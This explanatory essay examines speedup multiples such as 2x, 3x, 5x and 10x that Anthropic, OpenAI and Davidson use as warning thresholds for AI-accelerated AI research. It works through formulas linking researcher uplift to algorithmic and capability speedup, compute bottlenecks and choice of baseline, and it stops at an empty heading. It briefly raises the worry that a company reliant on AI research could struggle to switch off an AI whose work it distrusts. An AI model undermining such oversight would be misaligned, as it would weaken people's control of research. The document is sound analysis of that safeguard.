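# Choosing a numerical AI research speedup multiple as a warning threshold

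## What a speedup threshold is and which numbers have been proposed

A speedup threshold is a multiple of the normal pace of AI research, such as two or five times, chosen in advance as the point at which to act. In November 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, neared or met one such threshold. Its safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), sets the threshold at double the earlier rate of progress, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in the year before. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already had.

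### How AI research works and what could speed it up

Most AI research is a loop in which someone has an idea for training a model better, writes the code, and runs an experiment to test it. Experiments need computing power ("compute"), which is expensive and scarce, so a company with plenty of ideas may still have to wait for chips. When an idea works, the company gets the same capability for less compute. This is called algorithmic progress, or software progress. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) count better data, better code and better-run research as part of it, as well as better algorithms.

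Models also improve because companies train them with more compute. Multiplying the gains from compute and algorithms gives the growth in what researchers call effective compute. In an example from Anthropic, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, giving 9 × 9, or 81-fold, growth. In general, if effective compute normally grows by a factor of *g* each year, a speedup of *m* makes the yearly growth *g* to the power *m*. On the same ninefold baseline, a speedup of 1.5x gives 27-fold growth and a speedup of 3x gives 729-fold growth, so a seemingly modest change in the multiple greatly changes how much effective compute a company has after a year.

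"Twice as fast" can describe several things. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises researchers' effective output, as if they worked that many times faster at everything. Algorithmic speedup is the factor by which AI raises the rate of algorithmic progress. Capability speedup is the factor by which models' overall rate of improvement has increased, from algorithms and compute together. Anthropic notes in a footnote to its own threshold that doubling one of these does not double the others.

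AI already does a good deal of the work of AI research and development. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from the low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues are concerned about a feedback loop in which better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which then builds even better systems. The loop can move quickly through software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, whereas new chips require years of construction and manufacturing.

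Several things can slow the loop. Easy ideas run out, experiments need compute and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and some steps take time (a training run can last three months or more). In the simplest models, what happens after full automation depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is below 1, progress slows; at 1 the pace holds steady; above 1 it accelerates. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from historical data on three subfields of AI. They calculate that at those values, with no other bottleneck, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. They acknowledge that their data are limited and their assumptions stylised, and the calculation starts from full automation, which no company has reached.

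### What a trigger is for

A trigger is a stated condition that, once met, obliges someone to act, for example by tightening security, notifying a government or stopping training. The main reason to set one beforehand is that there may not be time later. Chan and colleagues argue that research sped up severalfold would outrun ordinary policymaking, so preparations have to be in place before the evidence arrives. Some safeguards also take a long time to build, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft by a foreign state. IFP, a US policy think tank, gave a political reason in August 2026: people who disagree about whether AI will speed up research that much may still be able to agree on what should happen if it does.

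A research speed is an unusual basis for a warning threshold because fast research does no damage by itself. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons by starting from expected harm and working back to a capability. For automated AI research, they instead use the observed rate of progress, because faster research could worsen many harms and doesn't lead to any particular one.

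### The published numbers

Anthropic has reworded its threshold several times, and the table follows it through the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from version 2.2 (2025) through versions 3.0 (2026) and 3.1 to version 3.4. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) has a different number for a different quantity. The last two rows come from Davidson's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a note for the research institute Forethought.

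| Source and date | Wording | What speeds up | Compared with | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling": one year equal to "two years of the average rate of progress" | Effective training compute of the world's most capable model, observed or projected (2x) | Early 2018 to early 2024, about 35-fold a year | At minimum, security against theft of model weights by states |
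| Anthropic, version 3.0, February 2026 | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | "AI progress", with no further definition (2x) | 2018 to 2024 | A company plan, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
| Anthropic, version 3.1, April 2026 | "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities" | Capability (2x) | The rate expected without significant AI contributions to research | As in version 3.0 |
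| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | The same phrase, with "the fastest rate of extended progress" as a second comparison | Capability (2x) | Both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate, without significant AI contributions | As in version 3.0 |
| OpenAI, Critical level, April 2025 | "a generational model improvement" in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" | Time from one model generation to the next (5x) | 2024 | "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
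| Davidson, warning sign, March 2025 | "3 years worth of software progress in 18 months" | Algorithmic progress (2x) | 2020 to 2023 | Pause unless protective measures are in place |
| Davidson, danger threshold, March 2025 | "3X faster software progress than 2020-23" | Algorithmic progress (3x) | 2020 to 2023 | None of its own; the pause comes at the warning sign |

Anthropic's number has stayed at two, but almost everything else about its threshold has changed. The company added a threshold on AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. The upper level is the "dramatic acceleration" in the first row. Its 35-fold baseline is the product of three estimates: 4.2x a year from larger training runs, 2.8x from better algorithms, and 3x from improvements made after training, which Anthropic labelled an informal estimate. Two such years of progress in one come to 35 squared,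 which the company rounded to 1,000-fold, giving outsiders a figure to check. The February 2026 rewrite kept the two-years-in-one phrase but dropped the figures. Readers pointed out that the phrase could mean doubling the productivity of researchers or doubling the progress of models. Anthropic (2026) replied in April that it meant the progress of models.

The April wording compared progress only with an imagined world without much AI help. It would therefore have counted a doubling if overall progress held level but would have fallen by half without AI tools. In the July revision, Anthropic decided that this case should not count, because a level trend may well stay level, and added a comparison with the fastest rate it had actually observed over at least three model generations. The doubling must now also make further acceleration seem "likely", whereas in April it was enough that it "could"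 follow. Both changes make the threshold harder to cross. AI's part in the doubling still need only be plausible. Anthropic conceded in the change log that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Regardless of the speedup multiple, Anthropic would also count this threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five.

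The consequences of crossing the threshold have softened over the same period, and reaching 2x no longer stops anything automatically. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old policy as a binary trigger, past which the company would stop training unless it could be certain of safety. Since February 2026, each threshold has come with a plan for Anthropic and more demanding recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic declined to commit to on its own. The plan at this threshold includes ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work that AI searches for problems, and published risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. Anthropic must still delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if every close competitor has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match.

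OpenAI's trigger has a higher number and a harsher consequence. It requires progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to its o3 model, cut to four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. Five is a demanding multiple, because a company that ran at four times its 2024 speed for a whole year would make four years' worth of progress without meeting this condition, though it might by then have met OpenAI's alternative one, "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The framework's lower level, High, has no multiple. It applies when a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024, and the consequence is tighter security.

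*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's 5x threshold is too permissive compared with Anthropic's 2x, and that OpenAI never defined a "generational improvement" or how many months make "several". The criticism about definitions is correct. OpenAI gives one pair of models as an example but has no rule for which releases count as a generation. The comparison of 5x with 2x is weaker, since the two numbers apply to different measures and baselines. The proposed alternative to a speedup multiple is that OpenAI halt once METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, passes two months.

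OpenAI's wording may change. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would change the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite in progress. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI was still applying the existing framework and classed its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity under it. OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten version since.

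The Astra case also hints at what "halt" means in practice, because the framework calls for a halt at the Critical level in cybersecurity too. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release, kept its largest planned run on hold and left many Astra workloads suspended until they met a new security standard. Some Astra training continued under the stricter controls. This looks more like a partial slowdown than a full stop, though the case is not a clean test because OpenAI was also responding to a security breach.

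Google DeepMind is missing from the table because its framework describes AI progress as "substantially accelerating" without giving a number. Anterola and colleagues still think a common floor is possible. Their procedure is to measure AI progress, establish a baseline trend, and then test whether a new model breaks that trend. They report that the resulting floor covers the language used by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An outsider could then compare the three companies, which is hard to do with the current wording.

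Davidson gives the fullest reasoning for his numbers, though he called the work a rough note and asked for feedback. He chose 3x as the danger level partly because he expected it to require AI that can automate more than three-quarters of AI research tasks. A 3x speedup would also improve already very capable systems about as much in one year as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, with no extra training compute. He set the alarm at 2x to give a company some time between the warning and the danger level.

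If a lab normally halves its training requirements every year, an eightfold saving represents three years of progress. Davidson's warning sign is making that saving within 18 months (a 2x speedup), and his danger level is making it within 12 (3x). He uses three years' worth of progress because it is less likely than one year's to be luck, but he would accept one year's progress in six months where AI is very likely the cause. He recognized that a company may pass 2x and 3x almost together if research accelerates suddenly, so for that case he added a separate test of whether AI can carry out many research tasks on its own.

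### Where 1.5x, 3x and 10x come from

Other multiples used as reference points start at 1.5x, which Davidson gave as an example of AI help that a company could still call insignificant. His own danger level is the clearest source for 3x, and the organisers of a forecasting pilot also chose 3x when they asked about six years of AI progress happening in two. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of AI takeoff, also uses speedup multiples to mark stages.

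The 10x figure refers to different things in different sources. Chan and colleagues use it for the pace of AI progress some time after full automation, when a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Cotra uses it for researcher uplift, and she roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers may already need about 10x uplift to make the models improve twice as fast. If she is right, a threshold of 10x for researcher uplift and a threshold of 2x for the pace of model improvement would be reached at around the same time.

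### The legal position

The known numerical triggers are in voluntary company policies and research proposals. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two US state laws that bear most directly on frontier developers' safety policies, define catastrophic risk by the resulting harm, not by research speed. Anterola and colleagues summarise the test as contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. Chan and colleagues found that existing mandatory reporting rules either cover companies' internal use of AI for research poorly or do not specify which indicators a company must report.

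This literature doesn't mention any bill with a numerical speedup trigger either, though a search of pending legislation would be stronger evidence. IFP wants Congress to legislate transparency about automated AI research, and wants careful analysis behind any threshold for slowing it, but the summary of its proposals contains no multiple. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. They found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices legal requirements. Such a law can require a company to have a framework but still let the company choose the number in it and revise the framework later. Anthropic revised its framework twice between February and July 2026 and kept the multiple at 2.

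## What is being multiplied: researchers, algorithms or whole models

Anthropic's 2x threshold applies to the improvement of whole models, Davidson's 2x and 3x to algorithms, and Cotra's 10x to researchers. Two short formulas convert each kind of speedup into the next. The conversions are rough because nobody knows the inputs precisely, but they show how a company could truthfully report speedups of 10x for researchers, 3x for algorithms and 2x for whole models at the same time.

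### What researcher uplift means

Researcher uplift (*L*, for labour) is how many times faster a company's technical staff would have to work without AI to be as valuable to it as they are with AI. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt imagines staff who get no help from AI but can work four hours for every hour that passes, without burning out. If the company would be indifferent between that arrangement and its present one, its uplift is 4x.

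Greenblatt's earlier post, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, specifies some details needed to measure the speedup. The baseline is the AI systems that were public in January 2023. The company may spend as much on running AI as on salaries, and it gets a reasonable time, such as six months, to integrate the AI into its routines.

Greenblatt and Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, distinguish serial uplift (working faster) from parallel uplift (having more workers). *L* measures serial uplift. Ten times the speed is worth much more than ten times the staff, because ten people can't finish a chain of dependent steps ten times as fast and they have to keep one another informed. Cotra imagines every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes in the outside world, and she doubts that Anthropic could have matched that speedup, however many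 people it hired. If output grew with the square root of headcount (a made-up rate), ten times the staff would be worth a serial uplift of about 3.2x.

Asking how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI usually overstates uplift, because people use AI for low-value tasks that they would otherwise have skipped. The share of work that AI does is also a poor guide. Greenblatt notes that AI doing 90% of the work can be far less useful than a 10x serial uplift. METR (2026) tried to address part of this problem by asking AI users separately about speed and value, defining value as whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". *L* is closer to value than to speed.

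### From researchers to algorithms

Algorithmic speedup (*a*) is the rate of algorithmic progress divided by the rate without AI's help. Because experiments need compute, making researchers *L* times faster speeds up algorithms by less than *L*:

*a* = *L*^α

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour relative to experiment compute. Cotra uses 0.5, which means taking the square root of the uplift, so a fourfold uplift doubles the rate of algorithmic progress. Greenblatt prefers 0.55 and finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible.

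The formula comes from a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard way for economists to combine two inputs. Research output is labour to the power α times experiment compute to the power 1 − α. The exponents add to one because a company whose staff and experiments all ran four times faster should make progress four times faster. If experiment compute stays where it would have been anyway, only the labour term changes. The result is the speed at one moment, and it doesn't account for good ideas becoming scarcer.

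### From algorithms to whole models

Capability speedup (*c*) is the growth rate of effective compute divided by its growth rate without AI's help. Larger training runs supply part of that growth, and faster researchers do nothing directly to enlarge them:

*c* = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*)

The share of past growth that came from algorithms, *s*, is measured on a log scale because the gains from algorithms and compute multiply. In Anthropic's example, each factor triples in a year, so *s* is 0.5 and total growth is 9-fold. Doubling the pace means 81-fold growth in a year. Training compute still only triples, so algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. A 2x capability speedup therefore needs a 3x algorithmic speedup and, with α at 0.5, a 9x researcher uplift.

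With both α and *s* at 0.5, the conversions are:

| Researcher uplift (*L*) | Algorithmic speedup (*a*) | Capability speedup (*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 1.2x | 1.1x |
| 2x | 1.4x | 1.2x |
| 3x | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| 4x | 2x | 1.5x |
| 9x | 3x | 2x |
| 10x | 3.2x | 2.1x |
| 30x | 5.5x | 3.2x |

A large difference in researcher uplift corresponds to a smaller difference in capability speedup. If uplift is between 2x and 4x, for example, capability speedup is between 1.2x and 1.5x. Estimating uplift from capability speedup therefore widens the uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put capability speedup at about 2x, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3x to 3x. On the same inputs, that range corresponds to a researcher uplift of 2.6x to 25x.

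### How much the two inputs matter

Estimates of *s* depend on how fast algorithms have been improving. Anthropic's 35-fold baseline from 2025 gives an *s* of about 0.6, if improvements made after training count as algorithmic. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that reaching a given capability takes about six times less training compute each year. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, as in Anthropic's baseline, that gives an *s* of about 0.55.

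Other estimates vary more widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) contrasts an older figure of 3-fold a year, which covers only the first stage of training, with 16-fold to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. With the same 4.2-fold growth in compute, *s* would be 0.43 for the older figure and 0.66 to 0.74 for the newer ones. The newer figures measure how much less compute a later model needs to match a level that other models have already reached, and progress at the frontier may well be slower. Still, recent evidence leans towards a value above 0.5. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, and Greenblatt has raised his figure from two-fifths to two-thirds.

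The other input, α, matters even more. This table gives the researcher uplift that would double the pace of model improvement:

| Weight of labour (α) | *s* = 0.4 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65x | 39x | 21x |
| 0.5 | 12x | 9x | 6.3x |
| 0.55 | 9.8x | 7.4x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 6.0x | 4.8x | 3.7x |

The bottom-right and top-left corners differ by a factor of more than 17, and both are based only on values that Greenblatt has adopted or called somewhat plausible. His best guess is 5.3x. He understands the model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, to imply about 8x.

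Anthropic's own figure was much higher. In its April 2026 report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic mentioned a productivity uplift of 4x and estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger, or about 40x. Greenblatt objected that 40x would far more than double progress, and on his preferred inputs it would speed progress up by about 5.4x. But the table gives 39x as the uplift needed to double progress at α = 0.3 and *s* = 0.5, and an α of 0.3 is the low end of his own range, so Anthropic's figure isn't absurd. Anthropic hadn't published the calculation model behind its figure, though, and outsiders couldn't tell whether its 4x was serial uplift.

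Greenblatt's two conversions from labour speedup to overall progress nearly agree at 3x labour but differ more at 10x. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels*, he estimated that 3x labour gives roughly 1.6x overall progress. He cut the speedup above 1x by a quarter for compute bottlenecks, which leaves 2.5x for algorithms, and then set *s* at two-fifths. His 2026 inputs give 1.55x for the same labour speedup. The agreement is partly luck, because the earlier version assumed a weaker compute bottleneck and a smaller *s*, and these differences nearly cancel. At 10x labour, the old estimate was 3.2x and the new inputs give 2.7x.

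The same post names levels of AI after these multiples. A "3x AI" would feel about as smart as a fairly junior software engineer, though much faster and more knowledgeable, and a "10x AI" would feel about as smart as a median engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic. Greenblatt's next level is AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task a person can do remotely, where uplift might exceed 30x. The level after that is AI that is superhuman in general, for which he gives no multiple.

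### Why Kwa arrives at 3.5x and Cotra at 10x

In mid-2026, while working out what Anthropic's code output implied about its researchers, Kwa estimated that reaching the company's 2x threshold would need about 3.5x researcher uplift. He used only the first formula, which gives a doubling in the speed of algorithmic research for that uplift when α is 0.55. But the threshold is for whole models, and with *s* at two-thirds, the same uplift makes them improve only about 1.7 times as fast. Adding the second formula raises the required uplift to Greenblatt's 5.3x.

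Cotra applies both formulas in reverse. She starts from models improving twice as fast and infers that algorithms must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this to between 2 and 3 times because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Squaring this range gives an uplift of 4x to 9x.

That range applies when the speedup begins. Sustaining the speedup takes more uplift, because each improvement to an algorithm tends to be harder to find than the one before, and a company that moves faster uses up the easy ones sooner. In the past, hiring and new chips increased research effort fast enough to offset this. Suppose, for illustration, that effort had to double every year to keep algorithmic progress steady. A company whose algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast makes a year's worth of progress in under five months, so its research effort has to double in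 that time too. If hiring and chips still double effort only once a year, AI has to supply a further 2.8-fold increase each year. Since effort rises with the square root of uplift, *L* would have to grow about eightfold in a year to hold the new pace.

Cotra's allowance is smaller than that. She estimates that the necessary uplift after several months of faster progress would be perhaps 10x, but calls the figure very uncertain. It is slightly supported by the uplift of about 12x that Anthropic staff informally report. A threshold set at a fixed uplift would therefore not correspond to a fixed capability speedup. If a company's uplift stayed at 9x, its models' rate of improvement would slip back below double.

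### Whether computing power sets a ceiling

Both conversions let algorithmic speedup rise without limit as researchers get faster. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes one of the main objections, that progress requires compute-heavy experiments and that beyond some point extra thinking may not help without more chips. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the AI researchers interviewed named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so abundant labour wouldn't bring enormous speedups.

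Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), write research output in a more general form that allows for this. With experiment compute unchanged, their formula gives

*a* = [γ + (1 − γ) × *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight of compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily labour can replace compute. At σ = 1 the formula reduces to Cobb-Douglas. When σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and *a* cannot exceed γ^(1/ρ) however large *L* becomes.

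The ceiling can be very low. With equal weights and σ at 0.5, infinitely fast researchers would only double the rate of algorithmic progress. If *s* is also 0.5, capability speedup could not exceed 1.5x, so faster researchers alone could never trigger Anthropic's threshold. They could trigger it if σ were above about 0.61. At σ = 0.7, for example, the algorithmic ceiling is about 5x. At σ = 0, where labour and compute are strict complements, more labour adds nothing if the company has been using both fully.

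The data don't settle the value of σ. Whitfill and Wu estimated it in two ways and got very different results, with labour and compute as substitutes in one and complements in the other. Greenblatt thinks the Cobb-Douglas form is closer to the truth for increases below about 30x, but grants that it might fail for larger ones. A low ceiling would mean that much better researchers couldn't get much more out of the same chips. That is hard to believe, since a researcher with more time to think can choose more informative experiments, catch bugs before they waste a run, and test ideas on smaller models.

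Experiment compute doesn't have to stay fixed either. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have become faster has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. On Greenblatt's inputs, 4x labour alone speeds up algorithmic progress about 2.1 times, and 4x labour with twice the experiment compute speeds it up about 2.9 times. More compute therefore raises the maximum speedup, but makes it harder to tell how much of the speedup AI caused.

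METR's finding is the best evidence against a very low ceiling. If models are improving twice as fast, mostly because of AI's help with research, a ceiling of 1.5x is too low. However, the lower end of METR's range is 1.3x, which would fit under that ceiling, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A moderate ceiling, which would take effect somewhere above 2x, is consistent with everything published so far.

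### Which quantity a trigger should name

In *A breakdown of AI capability levels*, Greenblatt argues for using researcher uplift. People who disagree about compute bottlenecks, or about how much progress comes from chips, can still agree on what a "3x AI" is, because the definition doesn't depend on either question. Uplift also gives the earliest warning, since it has to reach several-fold before models improve twice as fast. Its weakness is that nobody can observe the hypothetical company used for comparison, which has faster staff and no AI.

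The measure can also miss important AI work that employees would not do themselves. A commenter on the post pointed out that companies now use AI to generate training data and grade other models' answers, at volumes no workforce would attempt. Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees would or typically do. The commenter answered that an AI might then score below 2x and still cause very rapid progress, for instance by mass-producing the practice environments in which models train.

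Algorithmic speedup, which Davidson's triggers use, is the closest of the three to the feedback loop in AI software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also uses it, and estimates that AI able to automate AI research would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. A company can't raise this number just by paying for a larger training run. But measuring it requires knowing how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates of that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

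Anthropic chose capability speedup. The argument for this measure is that governments and the public have to cope with the models themselves, whatever made them better. Outsiders can also partly track it through benchmark scores. But it responds late and depends on chip purchases. If algorithms were improving three times as fast as usual, capability speedup would be 2x if training compute kept growing at its usual rate, but 1.75x if that growth fell to half its usual rate. A 2x threshold would not be reached in the second case, even though AI was contributing exactly as much.

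A capability trigger also needs a metric. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Kaplan points out that this loss doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A speedup confined to the second stage would therefore not change pretraining loss.

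*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) separates the extent of automation from the rate of progress and argues that no single metric captures either perfectly. It suggests tracking several at once, such as staff surveys, how researchers spend their time, and the share of research spending that goes to capital. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* likewise proposes publishing how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. These figures would help to check a claimed speedup, but someone still has to decide which combination of them obliges a company to act.

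The discussion under *A breakdown of AI capability levels* contains a simpler fix, in which the threshold is met by either a 2x uplift on the work people would otherwise do or overall progress more than 1.5 times as fast. With α and *s* at 0.5, a 2x uplift yields a capability speedup of only 1.2x, so the uplift condition would normally be met first. The progress condition would catch AI that helps in ways no employee would have tried. This looks better than either condition alone, and it sets a separate number for each quantity, which any such trigger needs to do. With the same values of α and *s*, a company that adopted "2x" without saying what it applied to could be setting its threshold at a researcher uplift of 2x, 4x or 9x.

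## Faster than what: the baseline and the share due to AI

A company that tracks the improvement of whole models still needs something to compare today's pace with. Published thresholds compare it either with a past period (2018 to 2024 in Anthropic's older wording, 2020 to 2023 in Davidson's, and 2024 alone in OpenAI's) or with the pace the same company would have today without help from AI. Both comparisons are called a "speedup", but they can give very different numbers for the same company.

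### One company, four speedups

Suppose a company's models now gain 24 points a year on a capability index. The company has hired people and bought chips over the years, so even without AI its models would now gain 16 points a year. The other figures in this table are also invented.

| Compared with | Points a year | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 2018 to 2024 | 10 | 2.4x |
| 2024 alone | 12 | 2x |
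| Fastest sustained pace before AI helped much | 15 | 1.6x |
| The same company today without AI | 16 | 1.5x |

The company has crossed a 2x threshold if the baseline is either of the first two, and is well short of it otherwise. A simple formula connects the two kinds of comparison:

speedup over the past = speedup over no AI × drift

Drift is how much the pace would have changed without AI since the baseline period. Here it is 16 ÷ 10, or 1.6, and 1.5 × 1.6 gives 2.4. Hiring, more chips and new methods push drift above 1. If ideas get harder to find faster than the company adds staff and chips, drift falls below 1.

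Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anterola and colleagues compared it with Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The score rose from 145 to 161, or about 44 points a year. Anthropic's models had gained about 16 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, roughly the year 2024, so the speedup was about 2.7x. This figure is rough because it depends on approximate scores for only four models. In a passage that Kwa quotes, Anthropic described its progress as "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling". That is consistent with a 2.7x speedup if people's own advances explain much of the jump.

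### Cases where the two comparisons disagree

The next table sets the past pace at 1 and shows three cases in which only one of the two comparisons is reassuring.

| Case | Pace today without AI | Actual pace today | Speedup over the past | Speedup over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder, and AI makes up for it | 0.5 | 1 | 1x | 2x |
| Computing power grows eightfold, and AI helps too | 2.55 | 5.1 | 5.1x | 2x |
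| People invent a better training method | 2 | 2 | 2x | 1x |

In July, Anthropic stopped counting the first case as a doubling. Whether it should count depends on what the threshold is for. If the aim is to give governments and defenders time to adapt, there is no reason for an alarm, because they have as much time as before. But there is a reason if the aim is to keep people in control of research. Switching off its AI would halve the company's pace, so the company would find that hard to do even if it had begun to distrust the AI's work. Anthropic's separate test of whether its models could replace all its researchers covers only the extreme form of this worry.

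In the second case, Kwa supposes that researcher uplift reaches 3.52x while compute grows eightfold over two years, slightly slower than the yearly tripling he reports. He takes weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute from Greenblatt, so labour contributes 3.52^0.55, or 2x, and compute contributes 8^0.45, or 2.55x. Together they make research 5.1 times as fast. The company would have had the extra compute anyway, so a trigger that counts only AI's contribution would just reach its 2x threshold at this point.

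The 5.1x is probably too high as a speedup over the past, because the calculation treats all extra research effort as extra speed. Before AI helped, companies also needed more compute each year, partly because ideas were getting harder to find. If the eightfold growth only offset that difficulty, drift would be 1 and both comparisons would give about 2x. The first two cases therefore depend on the same unknown, which is how fast ideas get harder to find relative to the growth in staff and chips.

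Since July, Anthropic has required a doubling on both comparisons, so the lower number must reach 2x. This excludes the first case but misses Kwa's, where the comparison with no AI gives the lower number. Requiring 2x on only one comparison would include both cases, but it would also trigger a warning in the third, where AI has done nothing.

### Choosing the past period

Something like the third case has already happened. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of capability, apparently coinciding with the release of reasoning models in 2024. These models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Most of the years from 2018 to 2024 came before that change, so a company measured against the average for those years would show a speedup from the training method as well as from any AI help. A 2024 baseline includes part of the change. Anterola and colleagues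 accept either period, and note that the longer one gives a more precise trend while 2024 alone may give a somewhat steeper one. Google DeepMind refers to "historical rates" without specifying a period.

The choice of baseline affects how companies' thresholds compare. Anterola and colleagues calculate that Anthropic's older threshold of 2x, held for a year, and OpenAI's threshold of 5x, held for three months, produce the same extra progress. The first fits 24 months of normal progress into 12 and the second fits 15 months into 3, so both gain a year. On this basis they propose a common floor of five times the trend for at least three months, which Mythos Preview did not reach. But the two thresholds match only if the pace in 2024 equalled the average for 2018 to 2024. If 2024 was one and a half times as fast as that average, OpenAI's threshold would require a gain of nearly 20 months at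 the average pace.

Anthropic's current baseline is the fastest sustained pace without significant AI help, so a return to an earlier peak does not count as a speedup. But the fastest of several stretches was probably partly lucky, so this baseline overstates what the company could normally do and makes 2x harder to reach. The baseline can also rise whenever a company decides that AI had little to do with a fast period. Anthropic credited people with the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview. If the pace of progress at that time had lasted for three model generations and Anthropic had kept crediting people for it, that pace would have become the new baseline, and 2x would have meant more than five times the pace of 2024.

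A worse problem with a baseline that moves forward each year is that it can hide sustained acceleration. Suppose the pace of progress rises by half every year. Measured against the year before, the speedup is always 1.5x and never reaches a 2x threshold, even though the pace is about five times its starting level after four years. Against a fixed baseline, the speedup passes 2x in the second year. Anterola and colleagues insist on a fixed period for this reason.

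METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in a baseline period, which Mowshowitz gives as March 2024 to October 2025. This is sound as a single comparison, but it wouldn't work if repeated every year with a new baseline. If METR used the year to October 2026 as its next baseline, a company that kept up its doubled pace would show a speedup of 1x. AI was also already helping with some code by the original baseline period, so that baseline isn't free of AI. If that help had raised the pace by a tenth, twice the baseline pace would be 2.2x the pace without AI.

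The baseline also has to include the same kinds of models as the recent period. According to Mowshowitz, adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7x to about 1.9x. Internal models may well be ahead of public ones, so counting them only in the recent period would exaggerate the speedup.

Fixing a baseline requires records that companies may not have kept. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that leading AI companies develop standard ways to monitor how much AI speeds up their research now. They expect a company to hesitate to do this alone out of concern about competitors and regulators, so they suggest voluntary commitments or agreements that governments help to arrange.

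### What the attribution clause requires

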